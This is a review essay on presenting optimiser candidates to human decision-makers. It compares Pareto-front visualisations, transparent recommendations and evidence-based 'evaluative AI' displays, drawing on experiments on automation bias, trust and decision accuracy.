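Crossing lines show a conflict between objectives only if better values lie in the same direction on both axes. In the fermentation example, high yield is good and high cost is bad. Candidate A is above B on both axes, so their lines don't cross even though the objectives conflict. The designer has to flip one axis.

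The order of the axes matters even more, because crossings are visible only between neighbouring axes. If b and c are redrawn with objectives 2 and 3 swapped, b is lower on the first two axes and c is lower on the last two, so the lines cross once instead of three times. The new order makes it plain that b is better on objectives 1 and 3 and c is better on 2 and 4, whereas in the original order all the objectives seemed to conflict with one another.

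A chart with m axes has m − 1 pairs of axes next to each other. With eight objectives, that is 7 of the 28 pairs, so three quarters of the possible trade-offs aren't directly visible. A reader could easily miss a conflict between cost and safety if they are at opposite ends of the chart. Whoever orders the axes therefore decides which conflicts people notice, and showing the whole front was meant to avoid this kind of hidden judgement. Four well-chosen orders put each of the 28 pairs side by side once, so a program could offer those four views in turn. That would be easy to build, but the reader would have four charts to study.

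Parallel coordinates can also be ambiguous. Consider these two sets, again with low values better:

| | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set one, first candidate | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Set one, second candidate | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Set two, first candidate | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Set two, second candidate | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Both sets produce the same drawing, an X whose lines meet at 5 on the middle axis, even though the first candidate dominates the second in set one and there is a real trade-off in set two. Li and colleagues give a similar example and note that a different order of axes would separate the two sets. Giving each line its own colour would also work here, but not for hundreds of lines. *Visualisation with treemaps and sunbursts in many-objective optimisation* shows an example with only 50 candidates in which most of the lines are already impossible to tell apart.

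A heat map replaces the lines of a parallel coordinates plot with a grid, where each row is a candidate, each column is an objective, and each cell's colour shows the value. This avoids tangled lines, but small differences in colour are hard to judge, and patterns are visible only if similar rows and columns are close together. Gao, Nie and Li (2019) find in *Visualisation of Pareto Front Approximation* that heat maps get cluttered much as parallel coordinates do, and that reordering the columns can help.

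A radar chart is a parallel coordinates plot bent into a circle, so the axes become spokes and each candidate becomes a closed shape. People tend to notice the size of a shape, which depends on the order of the spokes. In the original order, candidate b's shape has less than half the area of c's. Swapping objectives 2 and 3 enlarges b's shape by more than half and leaves c's the same size, although no value has changed.

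A plain table gives exact values and takes no training to read. Sorting it by a column shows the best candidates on that objective. But the table gives no overview, because people can't see the shape of a trade-off in 300 rows of numbers.

The remaining option is a projection, a flat map that combines all the objectives and places similar candidates close together. It works for any number of objectives, but Gao and colleagues point out that positions on the map have no physical meaning. A dot further to the right isn't necessarily cheaper or safer, and the reader can't tell whether one candidate dominates another. Engineers who have to choose a design dislike projections because they can't read off the value of any objective.

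Gao and colleagues compared six techniques on fronts with 3 to 15 objectives and concluded that each did only part of the job well. In their basic form, all of these displays also draw each candidate as if its values were certain. For untested batches, those values are forecasts, so the front may be quite uncertain even if it looks precise on the screen.

### Narrowing the front down

Most tools for exploring a front let people narrow it. Brushing means dragging the mouse along part of an axis to highlight the candidates in that range. Filtering removes the others from view. In the fermentation example, an engineer who filters out everything above $750 is left with D and B, and may forget that E has six more points of yield than B and is only $30 over the limit. Brushing is safer because the rest of the front stays visible in the background.

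*ParetoLens* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser-based tool that shows candidates in two projections, one of the settings and one of the objectives, as well as in parallel coordinates and a table. Selecting candidates in one display highlights them in the others. Users can drag the axes to reorder them, and the program marks dominated candidates with crosses. Marking them is useful partly because dominated candidates can act as decoys in scatter plots and sway the choice between the others.

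One worked case is the design of the front of a car, with five settings for the reinforcing parts and three objectives. The candidates fell into separate clusters, and brushing showed that the third objective largely accounted for the clusters. Moving the axis for one of the settings next to the axis for that objective then showed that the two rose together within one cluster. An engineer could use a link like this to improve a design, but would have had little chance of finding it in a shortlist of four candidates.

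The linked displays can also help people recognise false gaps in a projection. In another case, a projection of a problem with ten objectives had empty areas, as if the optimiser had missed part of the front. The parallel coordinates showed that nearby candidates had almost the same values as the supposedly missing ones, so at least some of the gaps were distortions from flattening ten dimensions into two. Someone with only the projection might have ordered another search for candidates they already had.

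Weight sliders go further by letting people set how much each objective matters and see the ranking change. *From Information to Choice* (Oral, Chawla and colleagues, 2023) describes several such tools. In WeightLifter, users adjust the weights and can see how sensitive the ranking is to them. In Podium, users instead drag a few candidates into the order they prefer, and the program calculates the weights that would produce it. This suits people who know which candidate they like better but can't say why. *A Typology of Decision-Making Tasks for Visualization* (Brumar, Molnar and colleagues, 2024) notes that people can find it hard to express their preferences as abstract values.

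A slider sets the price of a point of yield, which was introduced at the start of this section, and lets the engineer try every price and see how the ranking changes. That is an improvement, but some candidates never reach the top. Add candidate F, with a yield of 73% at $700, which is on the front because it yields more than B and costs less than E. F ranks above B only if the price is more than $33 per point, and above E only if it is less than $27, so no position of the slider puts F first. An engineer who looks only at the top of the list will never consider it, but might still want it, for instance if the budget is limited to $700 and three more points of yield would satisfy a customer. Simple weighted sums miss candidates like F wherever the front bends inwards, which is a good reason to keep the full front on the screen beside the sliders.

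### Whether people choose better with these displays

*Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support* (Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic, 2018) compared parallel coordinates, a scatter-plot matrix and a table. Participants first did simple reading tasks, so the researchers could be sure they understood the displays, and then chose among holiday packages that differed on several attributes.

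There is no correct holiday, so the researchers measured accuracy by asking participants how much they cared about each attribute and checking whether their choices were consistent with their answers. Someone who claimed to care mostly about price and then picked one of the most expensive packages would score poorly. The researchers also recorded decision time and measured confidence directly and indirectly.

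The three displays performed about equally on most measures, with a slight advantage for the table, which led to faster decisions. Dimara and colleagues treat speed as a tie-breaker, which seems right for choosing a holiday or a two-week batch, where a few minutes matter little. They also call for more sensitive measures, so the similar results may be partly due to measures too coarse to detect differences.

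A deeper problem is that this measure assumes people already have preferences about attributes and can report them, while the case for the full front is that people form their preferences while choosing. If participants state their preferences first and then learn something from the display, a sensible change of mind counts as an error. If they state them afterwards, they may just describe the option they picked, and then every display scores well. Either way, the experiment can't detect the main benefit supporters expect.

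In *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2022), Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues tested scatter-plot matrices, parallel coordinates, heat maps and radar charts. They varied the number of options and objectives and scored how close participants came to the best option. Participants decided faster with heat maps, but no chart had a strong advantage in accuracy. Participants also seemed to take only a limited number of objectives into account.

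That ceiling is a problem for anyone who wants to show everything. If an engineer sees eight objectives but weighs only four, the other four drop out of the decision without anyone choosing to drop them. A designer who cut the list to four would at least have made that choice openly. The engineer may have ignored the least important objectives, in which case little is lost, but may equally have ignored the ones at the far end of the chart.

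The most encouraging result for visual tools comes from an experiment with FinVis, a program for personal financial planning, which Dimara and Stasko (2021) describe in *A Critical Reflection on Visualization Research*. FinVis users made better portfolio decisions than people who had the same information in a table. FinVis was built for one kind of decision, while the holiday experiment used general-purpose charts, so the two results don't really conflict. This suggests that fitting the display to the problem matters more than choosing between standard charts.

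In all three experiments, the researchers compared different ways of showing the options. They didn't compare the whole front with a shortlist, which would settle whether the whole front is worth the extra reading.

### How rarely researchers test the choice itself

Dimara and Stasko came across FinVis while checking how often designers of visual tools test whether the tools improve people's decisions. They searched the main visualisation journals and conferences and found 85 papers that presented a tool or technique and mentioned decision-making in the title or abstract. Only 5 (6%) included a quantitative evaluation with a decision task. Another 3 (4%) had participants make a decision in a qualitative study. The rest tested something else or had no user evaluation.

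In *Defining decisions in studies of visualization and human centered AI*, Jessica Hullman (2023) recalls finding the same pattern in research on displays of uncertainty, where most studies measured chart reading and confidence instead. Perception research has a similar gap. In *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task*, Quadri and Rosen (2021) sort four decades of experiments into 11 tasks, such as finding a value, sorting and spotting an outlier, but none of the tasks is choosing. Researchers have also never replicated most of the findings.

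The audit of tools by Oral, Chawla and colleagues started with 88 papers. In 60 of these, the designers claimed to support decisions, but only 27 of those tools supported choosing among alternatives. The other 33 only helped people explore data. All 27 showed the alternatives clearly, and 20 fully showed the criteria, but only 7 fully showed the user's preferences. The last figure weakens this view most, because if people discover their preferences by looking at the options, a tool should help them keep track of what they have discovered, and most of these tools don't.

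The audit counted features but didn't measure whether they help, as Oral, Chawla and colleagues acknowledge. They add that a simple, fast tool may sometimes be better than a flexible one. Professional decision-makers in many kinds of organisation have nevertheless asked for more flexible tools, with more ways to enter data and layouts they can adapt. Some have tools that don't fit the way they decide. One told Dimara and a different group of colleagues that "Computers don't give you much advantage over pen and paper", and drew flow charts instead. Others produced trees and lists of pros and cons when researchers asked them to sketch a decision.

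Defenders of showing the whole range can object to the laboratory tests. Cibulski argues that many studies use simplified decisions, from which we may learn little about real ones, and calls for field research with people who actually have to choose. An engineer choosing a motor that a company will build for ten years has a reason to spend an afternoon working out what they value, while a student picking an imaginary holiday does not. The objection is fair, but it isn't evidence that showing the whole range helps people choose.

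Brumar and colleagues responded to the same gap by defining the tasks more carefully. They reviewed 69 papers and divided decisions into three kinds: choosing the best options, finding the options that pass a threshold, and creating something new from the options. A large decision can combine several of these. Our engineer might drop every recipe above a cost limit, choose among the rest, and then merge two of them into a new recipe. The distinction is useful because a filter suits the threshold step and a trade-off chart suits the choice. But Brumar and colleagues tested their scheme by interviewing nine visualisation experts who had built such tools, and didn't measure whether it helped anyone choose better.

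The evaluation of ParetoLens has the same weakness. It consists of three worked cases with a fictional analyst and interviews with six experts, who liked the linked displays. Two of the six had helped shape the design, and one of those two is a co-author. Most of the experts develop or apply optimisation algorithms, and much of the tool is for checking whether an algorithm has covered the front. Some worried that the screen didn't show what the candidates meant in practice. Ma and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the actual structures, so that users could recognise the car part that a line on the chart represents.

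A fairly simple experiment could directly test the case for showing the whole front. Researchers could give people a shortlist, let them choose, then show them the full front and offer a swap. Some people would swap just because they could, so a control group should get the same offer after a second look at the same shortlist. If both groups swapped equally often, the shortlist probably left out little that mattered to them. If people who saw the full front swapped far more often, and still preferred their new choice weeks later, that would be good evidence that the shortlist left out something they wanted.

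## The case for recommending one candidate and showing the reasoning

A person with ten seconds to choose can't study a Pareto front and may not even have time to read a list of four candidates. Pilots and military operators are often in this position. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have mostly argued that in such cases the display should recommend one candidate, explain why, and show the predicted outcome, so that the person can notice when the recommendation is wrong.

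The case for showing the reasoning depends on people catching the model's errors. A recommendation without reasons is quick to follow, whether it is good or bad.

### Three levels of transparency

The usual guide to what such a display should contain comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, started from Mica Endsley's theory of how people keep track of a changing situation. In that theory, people notice the elements of the situation, work out what they mean together, and then project what will happen next. Chen and colleagues' model has the program supply three matching kinds of information about itself:

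- Level 1 is the plan: what the program proposes, its goal and its current state.
- Level 2 is the reasoning, including the constraints and trade-offs behind the plan.
- Level 3 is the projection: the expected outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty in both.

For the fermentation tank, level 1 might be "run candidate 2". Level 2 could add that slow feeding has raised yields in past batches and that candidate 3 needs more air than the pump can deliver. Level 3 could give an expected yield of 71%, with a note that nobody has run the tank this warm before.

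Level 2 can be shown with graphics instead of text. In one design that Chen and colleagues describe, an operator picks from several uncrewed vehicles on a map. A vehicle's icon is larger if it can reach the target sooner, and more solid if its equipment suits the job better. An operator who wonders why the program passed over the nearest vehicle can see from its faint icon that its equipment is less suited to the job.

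In Endsley's theory, each level builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues don't require the levels of a display to do so, and suggest that someone very short of time may need only the plan and its projected outcome. Such a display would omit the reasoning when the argument for a recommendation is strongest. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, reported that nobody had tested the suggestion.

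Chen and colleagues also say that when a program is unreliable, a more transparent display should lower people's trust in it by showing them how it works.

### Choosing between two plans

The most favourable evidence comes from simulated missions with several uncrewed vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants chose between two plans for each mission, and the program always recommended plan A. Each participant did eight missions with each of three displays. In three of the eight, plan A was the wrong choice because the program hadn't accounted for outside information, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report. Participants received this information in messages, so they could in principle spot the problem.

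The basic display showed only the plans. The middle one added the reasoning, such as how speed and sensor coverage had affected the recommendation. The fullest also listed uncertainties, such as how fog might affect a vehicle's speed. The first two columns below come from the rates Bhaskara reports, and the last averages them, weighted by the experiment's ratio of five good recommendations to three bad ones.

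| Display | Accepts A when it is right | Rejects A when it is wrong | All choices correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who always accepted plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time. Participants did better than that with every display, and much better with the fullest one. Adding the uncertainties barely changed how often they accepted good recommendations, but it raised the rate of correct rejections by 14 percentage points. The extra information didn't slow them down, and they didn't report a heavier workload.

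Stowers and colleagues then tested 53 students on a similar task, again with a program that recommended plan A and was right in five cases out of eight. This time, even the simplest display included the reasoning. A second display added each plan's projected success on time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, and a third added what the program was unsure about and what it had assumed instead. For example, participants could read that the length of a search was uncertain and that the program had assumed a short one. Participants chose correctly more often as the display added projections and uncertainties, with no measured rise in workload. However, Bhaskara notes that an early account of the experiment gave no statistical tests for these rates, and that participants found the fullest display the least usable.

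A second, related experiment with 29 participants found no difference in performance between displays. A sample that small could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so the result is weak evidence against the earlier findings.

With only two plans, rejecting a bad recommendation means choosing the better plan, but an engineer with four candidates could reject the recommended one and pick something worse. Chen and colleagues allow for this in their list of possible outcomes, which includes replacing a wrong recommendation with another wrong answer. The two-plan experiments can't show how often that happens, and they probably make rejection look safer than it would be with more candidates.

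### A more reliable program

The top recommendation from Mercado and colleagues' program was wrong three times in eight, so participants had good reason to check every plan. Few laboratories would keep an optimiser that unreliable. Monica Tatasciore, Shayne Loft and colleagues have run a series of experiments with a more accurate program. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions with advice that was right 75% of the time. They had up to 25 seconds per mission to choose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Conditions along the route, such as rain, could change any of these.

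The basic display showed how much weight the program gave to each measure. The fuller one added bar charts with the program's score for each vehicle and symbols for the conditions it had taken into account. If the program had not accounted for the rain, the chart had no rain symbol, so a participant could detect the error just by comparing the chart with the map.

With the fuller display, participants accepted good advice 91% of the time, compared with 86% without it, but they rejected bad advice at almost the same rate (73% compared with 72%). They also made correct choices about a second faster and found the work slightly easier. These are real benefits, but showing the reasoning didn't help participants catch errors, which was the main argument for it.

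The practice missions, which participants completed before seeing any advice, give a rough idea of how much the recommendation itself helped. In those missions, participants picked the better vehicle 83% of the time and took about 14 seconds. With the basic display, they were about as accurate but more than two seconds faster. With the fuller display, accuracy was about four percentage points higher. Participants had also had more practice by then, which may explain some of the improvement.

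An earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, which the 2024 paper discusses, may explain why Mercado and colleagues' participants caught more errors when they saw the reasoning and these participants did not. Gegoff and colleagues' participants learned before each block of missions how reliable the program was. Fuller reasoning helped them reject bad advice when they knew the program was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. People who expect the advice to be right may not study the reasons closely enough to find a mistake. If so, showing the reasoning protects people least when they use highly reliable programs, which are the ones they are most likely to want to use.

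Results from the same group vary. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), the fuller display made decisions faster but no more accurate. When participants could choose how much to see, they asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions, more often on those they found difficult, but having the choice didn't improve their accuracy. Accuracy still improved with fuller reasoning in the group's pooled data.

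This kind of display is supposed to be most useful under time pressure. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds per mission. The shorter limit made them less accurate and increased their workload. Showing fuller reasoning improved accuracy overall but didn't offset the harm from the shorter limit. Since every participant saw a recommendation, the experiment doesn't show whether people in a hurry do better with one than without.

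### Whether the program should state its confidence

A program could instead show people when to be careful. In the 2024 experiment, about half the participants also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They learned that these labels meant 90% and 60%, which matched how often the advice was right. Seeing the labels made no overall difference to accuracy, decision time or trust.

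When the program's advice was labelled highly confident, participants accepted more of the good advice but rejected only 64% of the bad, compared with 74% when it was labelled somewhat confident. The extra trust on some missions and the extra caution on others roughly cancelled out. Compared with accepting every recommendation, checking the advice slightly lowered participants' accuracy on the highly confident missions, to about 88%, and raised it a lot on the others, to about 82%.

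In an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots deciding how to handle ice on the aircraft did benefit from seeing the program's current confidence. They followed less bad advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, and some pilots did the opposite whenever confidence was low, which worked well except when the advice was right. A label that means "probably wrong" is easier to act on than one that means "right six times in ten", because with the second the person still has to work out which four are bad.

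The notes in Mercado and colleagues' fullest display described a specific problem, such as the effect of fog on speed, but gave no estimate of how likely the recommendation was to be right. Such notes show people what to check. This may be why the display increased correct rejections when an overall confidence label did not, although the two programs also differed in reliability. If so, "no past batch ran above 36 degrees" would be more useful for the fermentation tank than "somewhat confident", because the engineer may know what happens to the organism at 37.

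### When more information makes people check less

Even a specific detail can do harm if the person can't tell what it means. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments in which participants guided a convoy of three vehicles, one crewed and two uncrewed, through a simulated town. A program sometimes recommended a change of route, which participants accepted or refused. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third saw the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour.

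In the first experiment, participants had no information about the proposed alternative route. Those who saw the reason for the recommendation accepted fewer bad recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation. Also showing the age of the report removed this benefit. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. An hour-old report of fog might be out of date, and participants who can't check may just accept the program's recommendation.

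Trust ratings hardly followed performance. According to Bhaskara, the group that saw only the reason wrongly accepted the fewest recommendations but trusted the program least on average, and the group that also saw the report's age trusted the program most. A designer who relied on a trust questionnaire would have chosen the worse of those two displays.

In the second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route, and the reason then made little difference to how often they accepted bad recommendations. The age of the report again seemed to make participants complacent, and they performed worse and decided faster. Results also depended more on individual traits such as spatial ability. Wright and colleagues suggest that giving people more information about the situation can reduce some of the harm from confusing explanations. In a laboratory, that would mean showing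 the past batches as well as the program's reasons.

People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the data themselves. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots to divert aircraft to new airports with the help of a NASA planning program. The pilots could always open the weather reports and approach charts behind a recommendation. Some recommendations included the chance of a successful landing, and some also included the reasons for that figure. With more explanation, the pilots trusted and agreed with the program more, checked its data less and looked at fewer alternatives.

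Sadler and colleagues take this as support for transparency, which it would be if the recommendations were always sound. In this experiment, each one was the best available option by the planner's own calculation, so the pilots lost little by checking less. We can't tell from the experiment what would have happened with a bad recommendation, but pilots who had stopped opening the weather reports would have been less likely to catch one. In a later experiment, published in 2021, Bhaskara and colleagues found that fuller reasoning led people to reject less of a program's bad advice.

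### The pull of the first suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to miss problems because the machine raised no alarm, and to act on bad advice despite signs that it is wrong. The second error is the main danger when a program recommends a candidate.

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) compared versions of a tool that airline pilots used to reroute flights around bad weather. In one version, pilots sketched their own routes and the computer worked out the consequences. In another, the computer proposed a route straight away. When the computer's route was poor, pilots who saw it first were more likely to choose it, although they could have explored others. A recommendation can apparently influence which alternatives a person looks at,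 and the reasons given for it can't correct for an option the person never considers.

A tutoring study measured the effect more directly, though its participants judged single items instead of choosing from a set. In Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel read short messages in which a tutor praised a student, and decided whether the praise was effective. A language model, GPT-4, labelled each message, and the researchers selected items so that its labels were right 80% of the time. Each participant worked with several displays:

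| | No AI | AI label | Label and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors when the AI was wrong, tutors | 52% | 66% | 75% |
| Errors when the AI was wrong, panel | 54% | 76% | 80% |
| Errors when the AI was right, tutors | 25% | 21% | 16% |
| Errors when the AI was right, panel | 22% | 13% | 12% |
| Correct overall, tutors | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| Correct overall, panel | 71% | 74% | 75% |

Without help, participants misjudged more than half of the items that the AI got wrong. A wrong label raised the error rate on these items by 14 points among tutors and 22 among the panel. Adding written reasoning raised it further, but also made people more willing to accept correct labels. The overall gain in accuracy from adding reasoning wasn't statistically significant, and participants took over 10 seconds per item with it, compared with 6 or 7 with the label alone. Highlighting the relevant words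 in the message instead didn't significantly affect how often people followed wrong labels, but it took as long as the written reasoning.

The written reasoning in this study was an argument for the label, even when the label was wrong. The bar charts in the vehicle experiments showed the program's calculation, including its omissions, so a careful reader could find the mistake. This difference is a good reason to prefer reasoning that people can check against something else, although the charts didn't make people better at catching errors.

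Participants in the tutoring study also never reached the AI's 80%, whereas participants in Mercado and colleagues' experiment did much better than their program. This is most likely because the vehicle operators had information the program hadn't used, while the tutors read the same message as the AI. An engineer who has seen only the same past batches as the surrogate model is in the tutors' position, and might do better to accept its recommendation if the model has a good record.

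### Describing the situation or giving an instruction

A status display describes a problem without recommending a response, while a command display recommends one. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared the two with pilots flying a simulator in icing conditions. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can call for opposite responses. The status display showed pilots where the ice was, and the command display showed them how to respond.

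Both displays helped pilots when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no display, and the command display did more harm. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays are probably the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

The result is a problem for the human-factors case because it comes from time-pressured work, where recommendations are supposed to help most. A pilot who reads an instruction can follow it without thinking about what to do, but one who reads "ice on the tail" still has to think, and may then notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as it would with ice there. For the fermentation tank, a status display might show that candidate 3 will probably run short of oxygen after 40 hours, and leave the engineer to decide whether that rules it out. A display could go further and give reasons for and against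 each candidate without recommending any.

However, Sarter and Schroeder compared a command display, which told pilots what to do, with a status display, which showed where the ice was. They didn't test a command display that also gave its reasons, so their experiment shows the risk of a bare recommendation more clearly than the risk of an explained one. But the explained recommendations in the tutoring study suggest that adding reasons can make the problem worse.

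### Whether it matters that a machine made the recommendation

People may also accept or reject a candidate because of where it came from. Westin, Hilburn and Borst tested this with air traffic controllers. They recorded how each controller resolved a set of conflicts, in which aircraft were on course to come too close together. Later they showed the controllers the same conflicts in disguised form, and presented either the controller's own earlier solution or one in a different style as the computer's advice. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often, but still rejected some of them.

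The controllers may have rejected earlier solutions because they distrusted the machine, or because people don't always solve the same problem the same way twice. To find out, researchers would have to present the same solution to some controllers as a computer's and to others as a colleague's. The controllers' acceptance of familiar solutions matters more in practice, because a program that imitates its user's habits will probably win more agreement without giving better advice.

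Hiding the source removes any effect of the label. In *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment of patients with prostate cancer* (McIntosh et al., 2021), doctors compared two treatment plans for each patient, one from a machine-learning program and one from human planners, without knowing which was which. They chose the program's plan 83% of the time in a simulation with past patients, but 61% of the time when the chosen plan would actually be used for treatment. The share of the program's plans that they judged acceptable fell much less, from 92% to 86%.

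The doctors didn't know the source in either phase, so a simple prejudice against machines can't explain the drop. They may have looked harder at the plans, or applied different standards, once a patient's treatment depended on the choice. The patients in the two phases also differed. In the vehicle experiments, most participants were students, and a bad choice only lowered their score. People with something at stake might study the reasoning more carefully and catch more errors.

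## The case for setting out reasons for and against each candidate

A person given a recommendation only has to decide whether to accept it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that a display should instead keep people thinking about the options. Miller imagines two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it, but never an answer. At a talk, Miller asked an audience of more than 100 which friend they would prefer, and only three picked Bluster.

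Miller calls Prudence's approach evaluative AI. The program may narrow down the options, but it doesn't recommend one. The person decides which options to examine, and the program presents the evidence for and against each. Miller objects that an explained recommendation gives only the evidence that supports the recommended option and counts against the others, so it helps to persuade people who have already fixated on the recommendation. The results of a more recent experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), fit this account. Explanations written by language models made people follow the AI more often, but largely in cases where the AI was wrong, and people's accuracy hardly changed.

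Miller also cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good reason to show the evidence against a candidate, although the study examined the trainees' own habits, without any display.

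Miller gives the example of a screen for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itching and recent colour change as evidence against. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind. For the fermentation tank, the display might list the high temperature as a reason against candidate 2 and slow feeding as a reason for it, because slow feeding has been associated with high yields.

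Miller recommends the approach for infrequent, important decisions, where the person is accountable and has time to think. The choice of a two-week batch qualifies. But people often ignore explanations, and Miller accepts that they may ignore evidence too. The approach also takes more effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people may prefer a simple recommendation. The audience's vote for Prudence is weak evidence that people would use the approach, because they may admire one kind of advice but use another when busy.

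### Tests against a recommendation

To test the idea, researchers needed a way to calculate the evidence for every option. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used the weight of evidence, which measures how far a fact should shift the odds of a hypothesis:

weight = log (chance of the fact if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the fact if it is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose a quarter of past batches yielded more than 70%, so the odds of a high yield are 1 to 3. The feed was slow in 60% of the high-yielding batches and 20% of the others, so a slow feed has a weight of log 3, or 1.1. The tank ran warm in 15% of the high-yielding batches and 30% of the others, so a warm tank has a weight of log 0.5, or −0.7. For a warm batch with a slow feed, the two weights together multiply the odds by 1.5, which raises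 the chance of a high yield from 25% to 33%.

Adding the weights is safe only if the facts are independent once the result is known. If past warm batches usually also had a slow feed, the sum partly counts the same batches twice.

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as age and location. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw only that evidence. A third group saw the evidence for and against each of the three price bands, also without a prediction. Each person judged 12 houses, and the model was wrong about six of them.

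| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on every price band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the model when it is right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Same answer as the model when it is wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between how likely people thought an answer was to be right and whether it was, so lower is better. The third group scored best and took no longer than the others. Its members agreed with the model less, and they also better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. They agreed with it over 20 points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with about 8 points in the first group.

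However, the model's poor record favoured any display that reduced agreement. Showing the full evidence instead of the prediction lowered agreement by 7 points when the model was right and by 21 points when it was wrong. If agreement rates stayed the same with a better model, and every rejected error became a correct answer, showing the prediction would produce more correct answers once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. An engineer with a reliable surrogate model might therefore get fewer correct answers by switching to evidence alone.

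Evidence can also mislead people as much as a recommendation can. In a follow-up where participants explained their answers, the evidence shown for one house favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, although the house's actual price was high.

A second test did not repeat the improvement in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people puzzles of 16 words and asked whether the words contained a particular theme. Some people had no help, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without further information, and some got evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People given only evidence took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those given only a recommendation.

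The groups did make different mistakes. Imagine that half the puzzles contain the theme. One person spots 60% of the real themes and wrongly accepts 20% of the false ones, and another spots 80% and wrongly accepts 40%. Both are right 70% of the time, but the second needs less evidence before saying yes. Benk and Miller measured this threshold with a standard formula:

threshold = −½ × [Z(share of real themes accepted) + Z(share of false themes accepted)]

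Z converts a percentage to its position on a normal curve. The first person's threshold is 0.29 and the second's is −0.29. In the experiment, recommendations lowered people's thresholds, and recommendations with explanations lowered them most, while evidence alone had no significant effect on them. People who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at it, but recommendations shifted their thresholds just as much as other people's.

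Benk and Miller call the shift to a lower threshold a hidden bias. It would be harmful in a police investigation, where a false match could ruin someone's life. But people without help were cautious in this task, and a lower threshold might help a laboratory that keeps rejecting good recipes.

### Explaining the settings

For an optimiser's candidates, the evidence has to cover the acquisition score as well as the forecast. *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2024) describes ShapleyBO, a method that divides the score among the settings. It uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing out a team's winnings according to what each player added.

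Suppose the average recipe scores 60. Fixing the temperature at the candidate's value raises the average to 66, fixing only the feed rate raises it to 62, and fixing both raises it to 74. Temperature adds 6 points if it is fixed first and 12 if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 9. The feed rate adds 2 or 8, so its value is 5. The two values add up to the full 14-point gain.

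When the score is the sum of predicted performance and uncertainty, each setting's share of the score can be split into the same two parts. The engineer might find that most of the temperature's 9 points come from a higher predicted yield, while most of the feed rate's 5 points come from uncertainty, because nobody has fed the tank that slowly before. An engineer who wants a safe batch could then keep the temperature and ask for a more familiar feed rate.

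Rodemann and colleagues tested the method on a back-support suit with two settings, using the recorded preferences of 15 volunteers. A second optimiser simulated the person working with the main one, and replaced a proposal with its own whenever it judged the balance between the two settings' contributions to be wrong. For all 15 volunteers, this simulated partner did better than one that judged the raw settings, and the advantage was statistically significant for 10 of them. But the partner started with 90 data points and the main optimiser with three. When the researchers gave the partner far less information, every partnership did worse than the optimiser alone. The contributions evidently hold useful information, but the test can't show whether people would understand them.

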